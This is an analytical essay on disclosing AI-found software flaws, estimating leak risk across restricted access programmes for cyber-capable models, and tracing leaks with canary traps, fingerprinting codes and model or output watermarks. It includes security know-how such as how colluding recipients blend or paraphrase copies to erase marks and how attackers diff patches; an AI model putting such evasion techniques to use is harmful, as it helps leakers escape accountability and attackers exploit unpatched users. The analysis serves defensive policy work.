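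Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, raised a stronger objection in the same discussion, that hardly anyone may know about a bug even if anyone could find it, and a public report brings it to everyone's attention. Tarreau replied that a model on his own computer had found a recently published bug without being told where it was. He argued that if one model can find a bug, someone else will probably find it too and may already be exploiting it.

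Peisach is right that this doesn't make the bug public. Even if one criminal group already knows about a flaw, publishing it tells all the others. The case for publishing depends on how much faster it gets the flaw fixed. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman argued that the usual public process is the only way to handle so many reports, especially when they come with a fix. He also claimed that the findings are public anyway because models learn from their own output. That is less convincing, since some AI companies say they don't train on business customers' data, and people can run open models offline.

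The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's guide to reporting flaws, now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI's help to treat it as public. The stated reason is that several researchers keep finding the same bugs at once, often on the same day. The finder should not publish code that triggers the bug, but can mention that such code exists and give it to the maintainers privately. Tarreau hopes that withholding the code will slow down unskilled attackers, at least until models can rebuild it for them.

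The rule also removes a delay. Linux developers can hold back the fix for a secret bug for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but they release fixes for public bugs immediately.

The guide's rule goes further than Torvalds's argument, which was about standard tools and excluded government-scale efforts. The rule covers any help from AI, so as worded, even someone who finds a subtle flaw with a restricted model has to treat the flaw as public, although other people's tools may not be able to find it for months.

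### Why rediscovery makes a leak hard to prove

If attackers have a finding that a developer shared with its recipients, the likelihood that a recipient leaked it depends on the rate of rediscovery. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone leaks a given finding before its fix comes out, and a 3% chance that attackers find the flaw themselves. When attackers have the finding, a leak is then responsible about 40% of the time. If AI raises the chance of rediscovery to 30%, that figure falls to about 6%, and a developer that blamed a recipient would usually be wrong.

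Independent rediscovery also gives a real leaker a believable excuse. Two parties knowing the same flaw is weak evidence of a leak, and so is the timing, as the dispute over Dirty Frag showed. Copied details are much stronger evidence. When the Remote Desktop proof of concept appeared in 2012, Microsoft could tell that it matched material given to its partners. An exploit written from scratch for the same flaw wouldn't have pointed to them.

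### Why announce at all

An announcement can help defenders who will never get the restricted model. Carlini and colleagues advised these defenders to start searching their software with public models, install updates faster and plan for serious flaws in products that are no longer supported. Opus 4.6, which was already public, had found serious flaws almost everywhere the researchers looked. Without evidence of what was coming, few companies would have had a reason to pay for this work.

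Publicity can also attract money. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, on top of the $4 million from April. It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic would have spent without the publicity.

Outsiders can question a claim only if they have heard it. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page report published with the model lacked a count of zero-days, a list of them and a false-alarm rate. Anthropic now publishes some of these figures, though its count of confirmed findings includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

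Some details help attackers more than defenders. A hospital doesn't need to know that a particular kind of virtual machine monitor has an unfixed flaw, because it can't act on the information. The hash would have been enough to prove later that Anthropic had found the flaw.

### Google's early notices

Google Project Zero started announcing individual flaws before they were fixed. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced on 29 July 2025, it publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline, but no technical details.

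The notices are mainly for companies that build other people's code into their products, such as phone makers, which are often slow to pass on fixes. Willis hopes an early warning will make them ask for the fix and prepare to ship it. He thinks the notices don't help attackers, because everyone already knows that complex software has flaws.

Critics disagreed in *Project Zero* (2025), a Hacker News discussion. One cited libpng, a library for reading images, which had 41 commits in the previous three months. At least 25 of them didn't change the code, so an attacker who knew that one commit fixed a flaw would have at most 16 to check. A model could check those in an afternoon. In a project as busy as the Linux kernel, the same notice would hardly help an attacker. The danger is therefore greatest for small projects that publish fixes before releasing them, and they are also the least able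 to prepare a fix in private.

Google names some of the affected components very specifically. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unfixed flaws still within their deadlines, 25 of them in Apple's image codecs, which turn image files into pictures. An attacker learns from this which part of Apple's software to search and that it contains many flaws.

Small projects have other complaints. According to It's FOSS, Google's AI system Big Sleep, which follows the same policy, reported a flaw in FFmpeg's code for playing video from a 1995 Star Wars game. PiunikaWeb (2025) describes the resulting dispute over whether a rich company should put public pressure on volunteers to fix what its AI finds. In the Hacker News discussion, another commenter recalled that a vague warning about the monitoring tool atop had led to speculation and to harassment of its developers.

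Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, likes the pressure on makers but worries that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also points out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. But of the six flaws on the list that were past their deadline in November, five were in Android or Google's own Pixel phones.

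After 15 months, it is unclear whether the notices get fixes to users sooner. Google records when each fix first reached a user's device, but for most of the fixed flaws that date is still unknown. Google could give attackers less help by naming only the maker and not the component. But then a company that uses Cisco's openh264 video library, which had two unfixed flaws on the November list, wouldn't know that the notice concerned its own product.

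## The number and variety of recipients and the chance of a leak

Each organisation a developer admits to a defender-only programme can fix more software, but it is also another possible source of a leak. Even if each recipient is very unlikely to leak, the combined risk from a few hundred can be high.

### Adding up small risks

Suppose each recipient has a leak rate, the chance per month that it leaks, and that one recipient's leak doesn't affect the chance of another's. The rates then add up to a total of *L* per month. Over a very short time *dt*, the chance that nobody leaks is 1 − *L dt*. Multiplying these chances together over a window of *W* months gives exp(−*LW*), which means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*LW*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

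1 − exp(−*LW*).

The chance that nobody has leaked by time *t* is exp(−*Lt*). Adding this up over the whole window gives the expected number of months before the first leak or the end of the window, whichever comes first:

(1 − exp(−*LW*)) / *L*.

The table applies both formulas to a six-month window. The leak rates are illustrative, not measured. The recipient counts, 50 and 200, are roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after June.

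| Recipients | Chance of a leak at 0.5% each per month | Expected months without a leak | Chance of a leak at 0.05% each per month | Expected months without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.2 | 3% | 5.9 |
| 50 | 78% | 3.1 | 14% | 5.6 |
| 200 | over 99% | 1.0 | 45% | 4.5 |

At the higher rate, defenders lose about two of their three months when the number of recipients rises from 50 to 200. At the lower rate, they lose about one month out of five and a half. A six-month window is realistic. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of AI releases, cites a gap of four to seven months between closed models and open ones of similar ability.

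Some of the risk of a leak doesn't depend on the number of recipients. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April reportedly got access through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners wouldn't have stopped them.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The number of people with access matters more than the number of organisations. If each person has a 0.01% chance of leaking per month, a bank with 500 users is as risky as 20 firms with 25 users each. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants to its three access tiers, limits an organisation to 75 users in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. Administrators count towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it complies again. The limits don't cover colleagues who only read the resulting bug reports.

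The formula also assumes that every recipient holds the same secret. That is true of access to the model, but a flaw in a bank's payment software may be known only to the bank and its supplier. Admitting another 150 organisations doesn't make the details of that flaw more likely to leak. The number of recipients matters more for flaws in widely shared components, which many of them may have to discuss.

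Leaks aren't independent, because recipients share contractors and software. Suppose the only risk to 50 recipients is a contractor they all use, which has a 0.5% chance of leaking per month. The chance of a leak within six months is then 3%, compared with 78% if each recipient independently had that same monthly risk. But a single leak from the contractor could expose all 50. In reality, the contractor's risk adds to the recipients' own.

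A mistake by the developer can also affect many accounts at once. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again. It hasn't said how many people it removed or whether any of them should have been refused access.

Leak rates probably differ widely between recipients. If 49 recipients each have a monthly leak rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 5%, that one accounts for half of the combined rate. Removing it would cut the chance of a leak within six months from 45% to 25%. Excluding the riskiest recipient can therefore reduce the chance of a leak more than excluding dozens of careful ones.

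Many leaks are also partial or never reach anyone capable of using them. If only one leak in ten reaches a capable attacker, a leak rate of 0.5% does as much harm as a rate of 0.05% would if every leak reached one. The leak to hobbyists who say they built simple websites with Mythos Preview would be one of the harmless ones.

### Estimating how often people leak

The best-known attempt to measure such rates comes from research on conspiracy theories. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the chance that a secret comes out within *t* years as 1 − exp(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is each person's chance of leaking it per year. When the risks are small, φ is close to *Np*, so this formula is nearly the same as the one above.

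To estimate *p*, Grimes took three secrets that whistleblowers had exposed and assumed that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with 30,000 people and six years, gives about 4 leaks per million people per year.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate, with 6,700 people and 25 years.
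- The FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 per million, about 60 times as high.

The PRISM estimate counts the agency's entire staff of 30,000, because Grimes chose high headcounts to get a cautious lower limit on the rate. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people, the same calculation gives a rate of about 409 per million. But Robbins also points out that the sample leaves out secrets nobody has exposed, which would make the estimates too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

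Grimes also made a mathematical error, which nmrqip (2016) explained on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. His formula made the chance that a secret had already leaked fall when the number of people who knew it fell, but a leaked secret can't become secret again. Grimes published a correction that adds up the changing risk over time. His main conclusions didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

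In the same online discussion, the paper's editor, Chris Bauch, argued that three estimates were better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that the observations were too few to support any conclusion. Five years later, Grimes (2021) converted the lowest estimate to a weekly rate and reused it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

Suppose 200 recipients each give 20 people access for six months. Grimes's lowest leak rate implies a 0.8% chance of a leak, and his highest implies 39%. His model leaves out break-ins by outsiders. The leakers he studied wanted to expose wrongdoing, while an engineer with an exploit is more likely to be tempted by money.

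Microsoft's early-warning programme, MAPP, is a closer comparison. It had one confirmed leak and one suspected leak in its first 17 years or so. At 0.5% per member per month, just a dozen members would have produced about 12 leaks in that time. That rate looks too high for MAPP, unless most leaks go unnoticed, as Peter Williams's sales from Trenchant did for 30 months.

### What another recipient adds

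The first recipients can protect many people outside the programme, because a software maker's fix goes to all its customers. After getting early access to Mythos Preview, Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, according to Anthropic. Once the makers of the main operating systems, browsers and cloud services have joined, admitting another bank mostly extends protection to the programs that bank wrote itself.

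A late recipient can still add a lot if it makes software that nobody else in the programme covers. Anthropic chose its June group partly to fill gaps in industries such as water, healthcare and hardware. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Small open-source projects can matter as much as large companies. ITPro reports that more than 30 of them, including Python and cURL, had signed up for Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security company Trail of Bits to help maintainers fix the flaws that are found.

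Including recipients in more countries protects software that American companies don't make, but brings a political risk. The US directive that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 in June banned foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

To compare the benefit with the risk, suppose a programme's value is the amount of software it covers multiplied by the expected number of months without a leak. With 50 recipients and a leak rate of 0.5%, adding a 51st shortens the expected leak-free time by about a day, or 1.1%, so the newcomer is worth admitting if it increases coverage by more than 1.1%. The existing recipients each contribute 2% of the coverage on average, so a newcomer needs to be only slightly more than half as useful as the average recipient.

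With 200 recipients, the 201st has to add about 0.5%, as much as the average member contributes. If the developer admitted the most important organisations first, most later applicants will fall short of that. But at a leak rate of 0.05%, the 201st recipient needs to add only 0.14%, a little over a quarter of the average. The case for stopping at 200 therefore depends mainly on the leak rate, which nobody knows.

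This rule undervalues late recipients by not counting the flaws they fix after a leak, but it also overvalues them because fixes that come late in the window have less time to spread. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, a fix takes about nine rounds to reach every machine.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that a release decision should also count the time and money that different excluded defenders need to get an adequate substitute. A large bank might hire a security firm with access, while a volunteer may have to wait for the general release.

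### Tiers and entry conditions

Developers can admit more organisations at less risk by giving most of them a less dangerous service. The table shows the main security conditions, based on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak. With single sign-on, employees use one company login, which their employer can switch off.

| Access | Who can use it | Main security conditions |
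|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | No default limit on users | A second login check; new API keys at least every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Up to 75 people | Phishing-resistant logins; company accounts and devices; controls on outgoing network traffic; background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Up to 25 people | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
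| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | One adult per account | Identity check; physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Users and projects that an approved organisation switches on | Separate approval; single sign-on |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with further approval | The same, plus a list of permitted internet addresses for API use by default |

When access is tiered, each capability has its own total leak rate. If 1,000 organisations can use a model to confirm flaws but only 50 can use it to write exploits, only those 50 add to the risk that unblocked exploit writing will leak.

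Anthropic offers Mythos in all three of its tiers and varies the safeguards, so a thief with a Defense Access login reaches the strongest model but still has to get past them. OpenAI gives Blue users no access to its specialised cyber models and keeps the standard safeguards on its newest general models for them. A stolen Blue login is therefore less useful to an attacker, but honest Blue users also get less help.

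Strict conditions favour large organisations. A volunteer maintainer has no company devices or background checks, and can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access. Individuals can't currently apply for Daybreak Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Companies have practical problems too. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that if programs can connect only after someone uses a physical key, automated services may stop working until that person is available.

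Organisations also vouch for many of these protections themselves. Anthropic's console can keep a workspace switched off until its key settings comply, but it can't verify that a background check was thorough. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for finding a flaw, but such credits are weaker evidence than they used to be because AI has made flaws much easier to find.

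### Hosting the model and sharing only its results

Leaked access does less damage if the developer hosts the model and can close the account. Suppose 200 recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking access each month, and the developer closes every leaked account half a month after the leak. Over six months, attackers would lack access for an average of 3.7 months, compared with 1.0 if the first leak gave them permanent access.

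Hosting requires defenders to send private code and details of attacks outside their own systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists this as a drawback of restricted access, along with the time it takes to get permission when a safeguard blocks legitimate work.

A developer can also give defenders the model's findings without letting them use the model. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky, because someone who receives only a patch or an alert can't steer the model towards an attack. Its Claude Security service uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Approved security firms can also run the model for their customers and pass on only the results their staff have reviewed, so giving one firm access can protect hundreds of organisations.

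The findings can still leak from any of those customers, and the firm becomes a shared weak point. The scanning service is meant for code that customers own, but customers' projects often include legitimate copies of open-source libraries. An attacker with a business account could scan the same libraries and learn about flaws in them without getting direct access to Mythos.

### Admitting recipients in stages

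A developer can also start with a small group and add the rest later. Suppose it admits 50 recipients for the first two months and has 200 for the remaining four, each with a leak rate of 0.5% a month. Because the number of recipients changes, the calculation needs Grimes's corrected method of adding up the risk over time. The total is 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 4.5, so the chance of a leak by the end is still 99%. But the expected time without a leak during the six months is 2.2 months, compared with 1.0 if all 200 had joined at the start. At a leak rate of 0.05% a month, starting small raises the expected time only from 4.5 months to 5.1.

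Starting small also gives the developer time to respond to an early leak. News of the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview came out six weeks before Anthropic announced the larger group in June, so the company had time to reconsider its entry conditions.

The drawback is that 150 organisations lose two of their six months. This matters most for makers of industrial and medical equipment, whose customers are slow to install fixes. Anthropic's first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Admitting a few of those sectors' main suppliers at the start would probably have been worth the extra risk. Companies whose customers install updates automatically could more easily have waited.

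## Marking copies to trace a leak

If 200 recipients share a secret and it turns up in an attack, the developer has 200 suspects. To narrow the list, the developer can use a canary trap, giving each recipient a slightly different copy so that a leaked copy identifies its source. The name comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, though intelligence agencies already used the method. In the novel, each summary paragraph of a secret report exists in six versions, and each numbered copy has a different combination of versions. The report's author makes these paragraphs lurid so that journalists will quote them word for word.

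### Altered wording, decoys and tokens

Varying the wording is a good way to mark any document that people copy or quote. One copy of a bug report might say that a program "reads past the end of the buffer", and another that it "reads beyond the buffer's end". Both copies are equally useful for fixing the flaw, and the mark stays in the text when someone pastes it elsewhere.

A decoy is a false entry that appears in only one recipient's copy. Election officials in the Canadian province of Alberta put invented voters into each copy of the electoral roll they hand out. In April 2026 they investigated a searchable voter database that separatist activists had put online, and investigators traced it to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had legitimately received. Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, which quotes a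 CBC News report on the court hearing, reports that the activists said their data came from public sources. That would not easily explain an invented voter in the database.

A token is a decoy that raises an alarm when somebody uses it, such as a web address or password that appears in one copy and has no real purpose. Dragos used tokens to find out which AI providers were leaking prompts. A token can reveal a leak even if the stolen copy never becomes public. But a careful thief can read a report without using the token, and security software may cause a false alarm by opening the address automatically.

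### How a packet of data narrowed the suspects in 2012

A copy can also reveal its source without a deliberate mark, as happened in the Remote Desktop leak of 2012, after which Microsoft expelled a Chinese company from MAPP. The Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma had found the flaw on 16 May 2011 and written a packet, a short piece of network data, that triggered it. He sold the finding to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which built an exploit around his packet to confirm the flaw. ZDI notified Microsoft on 24 August, according to a timeline from the SANS Internet Storm Center (2012).

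A proof of concept appeared on a Chinese website two days after Microsoft's patch. Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak* reports that Auriemma found the packet in it identical to the one he had given ZDI. Somebody could have written a proof of concept that fast by working backwards from the patch, as Microsoft had warned, but their packet would almost certainly have been different. That left those who had handled Auriemma's packet, namely himself, ZDI, Microsoft, and the companies to which Microsoft had passed it.

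Two further details suggested that the leak came from Microsoft or its partners. The program contained the text "MSRC11678", a case number from Microsoft's Security Response Center, and its build date was November 2011, three months after ZDI's report. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure*, Auriemma concluded that Microsoft wrote the program for internal tests and that it probably leaked on its way to partners. He thought a Microsoft employee was the next most likely source and a break-in the least likely. He and ZDI denied leaking anything, and the case number supports their denials, because neither would normally have had a program that Microsoft built later.

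*Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) confirmed on Microsoft's behalf that the details appeared to match what MAPP partners had received. But every partner presumably had the same packet and case number, so these couldn't show which one was responsible. *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* (Network Computing, 2012) notes that Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech in early May without explaining how it had identified the company. Microsoft may have given each partner a slightly different file, or it may have traced the leak through download records or emails.

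### Eight marks for 200 recipients

Suppose every mark has two versions, which the developer records as 0 and 1. Each added mark then doubles the number of different copies the developer can make. Seven marks give 128 copies and eight give 256, so 200 recipients need eight. If each recipient lets 20 people see the report, 12 marks are enough to give all 4,000 people a different copy.

Eight marks are a bare minimum, because 200 of the 256 possible combinations are assigned to recipients. If an outsider independently finds the same flaw and the developer mistakes chance features of their report for the eight marks, those features would match some recipient's combination 78% of the time. With 20 marks, the chance of such a match falls to about 1 in 5,000.

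### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the copies differ. If one copy has the marks 00001111 and the other has 00110011, the third to sixth marks differ, and the recipients can set these as they like. They might produce 00111111, which could belong to an innocent third recipient. They can't find the other four marks, because their copies agree there.

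This doesn't require two companies to conspire. A contractor who works for two recipients may hold both copies.

Codes that resist this kind of blending rely on the marks the colluders can't see. Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed the first fairly practical one in the late 1990s. In its basic form, the developer puts the recipients in order and divides the marks into blocks. The first recipient has 1s in every block, the second has 0s in the first block and 1s in the rest, the third has 0s in the first two blocks and 1s in the rest, and so on. The developer then shuffles all the positions so nobody else knows which block a mark belongs to.

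Only the second recipient's marks differ between the first block and the second. If that recipient isn't among the colluders, they can't tell the two blocks apart, and whatever they do should leave a similar share of 1s in both. A clear difference therefore exposes the second recipient. The blocks have to be long enough for a real difference to stand out from chance. The full code combines many such pieces, and its length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), so preparing for four colluders instead of two takes 16 times as many marks.

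*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) reduced the fourth power to a square and proved that no code can do fundamentally better. For each position, the developer secretly picks a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with each recipient's copy, position by position, and gives each recipient a score. Sharing a rare mark with the leaked copy is much more suspicious than sharing a common one. If *p* is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √(0.9/0.1) = 3 points, and a recipient with a 0 loses √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3 of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing 1/3, which averages to zero.

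The square comes from comparing the colluders' scores with chance. In an improved version of the code, which also scores the 0s in the leaked copy, chance moves an innocent recipient's total by about √*m* over *m* positions. The colluders' totals add up to about 2*m*/π, so each of *c* colluders averages 2*m*/(π*c*). To keep the chance of accusing anyone innocent among *n* recipients below ε, the developer should accuse only those who score above roughly √(2*m* ln(*n*/ε)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average colluder reaches that score when

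2*m*/(π*c*) = √(2*m* ln(*n*/ε)), which gives *m* = (π²/2) *c*² ln(*n*/ε).

Doubling the number of colluders halves what each one adds to the score per position. The developer then needs four times as many positions, because the effect of chance grows only with √*m*.

This derivation treats the scores as bell curves, which is accurate only for large groups of colluders. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) proves that 23.79 *c*² ln(*n*/ε) marks are enough for any group of two or more colluders. For 200 recipients, two colluders and a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent, that is 23.79 × 4 × ln(20,000), or 943 marks. Tardos's original constant of 100 would give about 3,960. The table uses the newer formula with the same 1% chance of error.

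| Colluders | Marks for 200 copies | Marks for 4,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 943 | 1,228 |
| 3 | 2,121 | 2,762 |
| 5 | 5,891 | 7,672 |
| 10 | 23,561 | 30,688 |

The number of marks needed rises slowly with the number of people given separate copies, and much faster with the number of colluders. Fewer marks may be enough in practice, since the proof uses loose estimates.

Even 943 marks are far too many for a short document. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues) states that a typical system can reliably recover about seven bits per minute of video, so 943 marks would need a video more than two hours long. A two-page bug report might have 30 places where the wording can change harmlessly, which is plenty to identify one careless recipient. To catch two recipients who blend their copies, the developer would have to spread the marks over many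 reports and wait until the pair had leaked about 32 of them.

### What a developer could mark

Reports and test cases are the easiest things to mark when one organisation sends them to many others, as Microsoft does through MAPP. A test case often contains arbitrary values, such as names or padding, that the sender can vary between copies. In Glasswing, a partner usually finds the flaw with its own account, so at first there is only one copy. Marks become useful when the partner sends its report to a supplier, a maintainer and several other companies that ship the same code.

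A developer could also build a separate version of a search tool for each recipient. A tool can hold many more marks than a report because it contains much more text. But security teams will want to read and change its source code, and a leaker could have a language model rewrite the parts that look arbitrary.

The model's answers can carry marks too. *SAEMark* (2025) describes a watermark that hides a number identifying the user in the text. The model writes several candidates, and the system selects among them so that the finished text contains a pattern encoding the number. Anyone with the secret key can later decode it. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it would also work for a company that rents a model from someone else.

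The developer of a hosted model knows which account made each request and could search its records for a leaked exploit. Marking the model's output could help when the developer doesn't have those records. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for only 30 days by default, and some customers will soon hold the records themselves. *SAEMark* aims to identify the user without storing sensitive conversations, so the mark could still be used after the records are deleted. The method suits prose better than exploits, because there are fewer ways to write a line of an exploit that still works.

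Separate copies of a model offer the most room for hidden marks because each copy contains billions of numbers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) tests a scheme for models that use only some of their parts for each word. In the simulations, colluders who each held a marked copy averaged the copies' numbers to try to remove the marks. The scheme identified at least one colluder in groups of up to 100, and all of them in groups of up to 64. The paper treats one identification as enough to hold the whole group accountable, which seems optimistic if that person won't name the others.

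Colluders might instead compare copies to find the marked weights and damage only those. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes spreading the marks evenly and adding noise to all the other weights to keep the marked ones from standing out.

Such marks can't trace a leak to a Glasswing or Daybreak recipient, because recipients don't hold copies of the model. The marks could show which host lost a copy. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each of the four ran its own copy, two marks would be enough to tell the copies apart.

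There is no public evidence that Glasswing or MAPP marks copies for each recipient. Anthropic's description of Glasswing doesn't mention it. *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012) lists confidentiality agreements, short notice and expulsion as Microsoft's protections, but not marks. Microsoft strengthened its controls after the 2012 leak without giving details, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, so it may have added marks then. Either company would have reason to hide how its marks work, but not necessarily that they exist. Elections Alberta, for example, discloses in *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) that each copy of the list has features that identify who received it.

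### Rewriting removes the mark but keeps the finding

The flaw can't carry a mark, because it is the same for everyone. An engineer who understands a report can explain the flaw over the phone in a sentence, and the listener learns everything that matters. The public patch can't help trace a leak either, because everyone gets it legitimately and there is no short list of suspects.

Paraphrasing a report hides which copy leaked almost as well as describing it over the phone. A language model can rewrite a report in seconds and remove most marks that depend on wording. Marks in arbitrary facts are harder to remove. If one copy uses a test input of 4,096 bytes and another 4,112, whoever rewrites the report may keep the number because it looks important. But someone who writes a new exploit from the description may not need either number.

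Adding marks can make up for some of the ones colluders erase. *The Blob* (2020), a paper on tracing leaked software, notes that if colluders can erase a fraction *f* of the marks on which their copies agree, the code has to be 1/(1 − *f*)² times as long. If they can erase half of those marks, the code has to be four times as long, which is too long to fit in a short report.

The developer also needs to see the leaked copy. A private buyer has no reason to publish what it bought, and a seller can remove identifying details before the sale, as Peter Williams did with Trenchant's code. Canary traps therefore work better against people who carelessly post or forward material than against a professional sale.

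### Marks that get in defenders' way

Changing a proof of concept can break it. Some flaws cause a crash only if the program arranges its memory in a certain way, and a longer name or a few extra bytes can disturb that arrangement. A maintainer who gets the broken copy may conclude that the flaw isn't real, or that an ineffective repair has worked. The developer would therefore have to test every copy on both the vulnerable and the repaired program. For 200 copies, that means 400 runs, which would take almost seven hours of computer time at a minute each. That is manageable, but 400 runs may not be practical when the tests need special equipment, such as an industrial controller.

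Marks could also lead companies to write faulty detection rules. Van Horenbeeck explains that MAPP partners test their rules on a harmless trigger file. If a partner's rule looks for a marked value found only in its own copy, the rule will pass the test but miss real attacks. Microsoft's step-by-step instructions on which values matter reduce this risk, but a leaker can also learn from them which values are safe to change.

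Decoys waste defenders' time: if each of 200 recipients gets one invented flaw and spends two hours on it before giving up, they lose 400 hours in total. Maintainers already receive too many false reports from AI systems, and a developer that deliberately adds more will find it harder to get its real reports taken seriously. It would be better to put a decoy where nobody has work to do, such as an archive of old cases. An engineer fixing current flaws would never open the decoy there, but a thief copying the whole database would take it.

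### Why a match can point to the wrong person

A mark shows which copy leaked, but the person who received that copy may not have leaked it. An intruder could have stolen it from an honest recipient, or a colleague could have borrowed it to avoid suspicion. In 2008, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reportedly sent employees slightly different versions of an email to catch a leaker. The company's top lawyer, apparently unaware of the trap, forwarded his own version to the staff, which gave them a copy they could leak without being identified. The same thing can happen whenever a manager forwards a marked bug report to the whole team.

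Someone may also forge a mark. *SAEMark* doesn't claim to prevent forgery by people who know the keys, so anyone who stole a developer's key might be able to produce text that appears to come from a chosen recipient. Developers therefore need to protect the keys at least as well as the findings.

Finding no mark proves little. The attackers may have discovered the flaw themselves, or a leaker may have rewritten the report.

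Škorić and colleagues argue that false accusations must be extremely rare, because otherwise every accusation becomes doubtful. At a 1% error rate, a developer that investigates 20 leaks a year would accuse someone innocent about once every five years. Missing a leaker is less serious, because a person who keeps leaking provides more evidence each time. A developer could therefore treat a first match as a reason to check logins and downloads, and expel a recipient only if those records support the match.

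### What changes after the developer finds the source

Tracing can't make a leaked finding secret again, so the developer still has to hurry the fix. In the voter list case, Elections Alberta received credible information about the leak on 27 April and obtained a court order against further use three days later. By then the activists had opened a list of 2.9 million people to searches. The order gave the activists and the party four days to name everyone who had received the data, but it couldn't undo the disclosure. Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has no legal power to stop a party from passing the list on, and can only enforce the law afterwards.

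Marks can still be useful after they have been used to identify a leaked copy. Elections Alberta now checks petitions for the invented names from the leaked copy. A software company could similarly look for a known mark in later attacks to see how far a stolen test case has spread.

The larger benefit of tracing a leak is preventing the next one, because the developer learns which recipient to remove. Marks may also discourage people from selling. Based on the earlier figures for Williams, a sale loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 35%. For marks to deter sales, recipients have to know that the marks exist, but they shouldn't know where the marks are.

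Speed matters too, because a leaker may keep receiving secrets during the investigation. Microsoft took about seven weeks to name DPTech in 2012, and another monthly round of patches came out in that time. A developer with 200 suspects can't easily cut them all off while it looks for the leaker. If the leaked copy had a readable mark, the developer could suspend one recipient the same day and check the evidence before deciding whether to expel it.

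## Calculating how much a leak shortens the head start

Suspending the right account quickly limits how long a leak lasts. The damage also depends on how much faster the leak lets attackers work and how long defenders need to fix their software. *The Oracle's Gambit* models this race. The model doesn't include leaks, but we can use its success rates to roughly estimate how much a leak would shorten the defenders' head start.

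### The race between a patch and an exploit

The model is a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and decides how long to withhold a new AI model from the attacker, from 0 to 48 weekly rounds. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker uses the previous one until that period ends. The laboratory can also withhold the new AI model from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over up to three flaws, and each takes one action a week.

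The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can also get an exploit by diffing it, without having found the flaw. Shipping always succeeds, while each of the other steps has a fixed chance of success each week, and a player who fails can try again.

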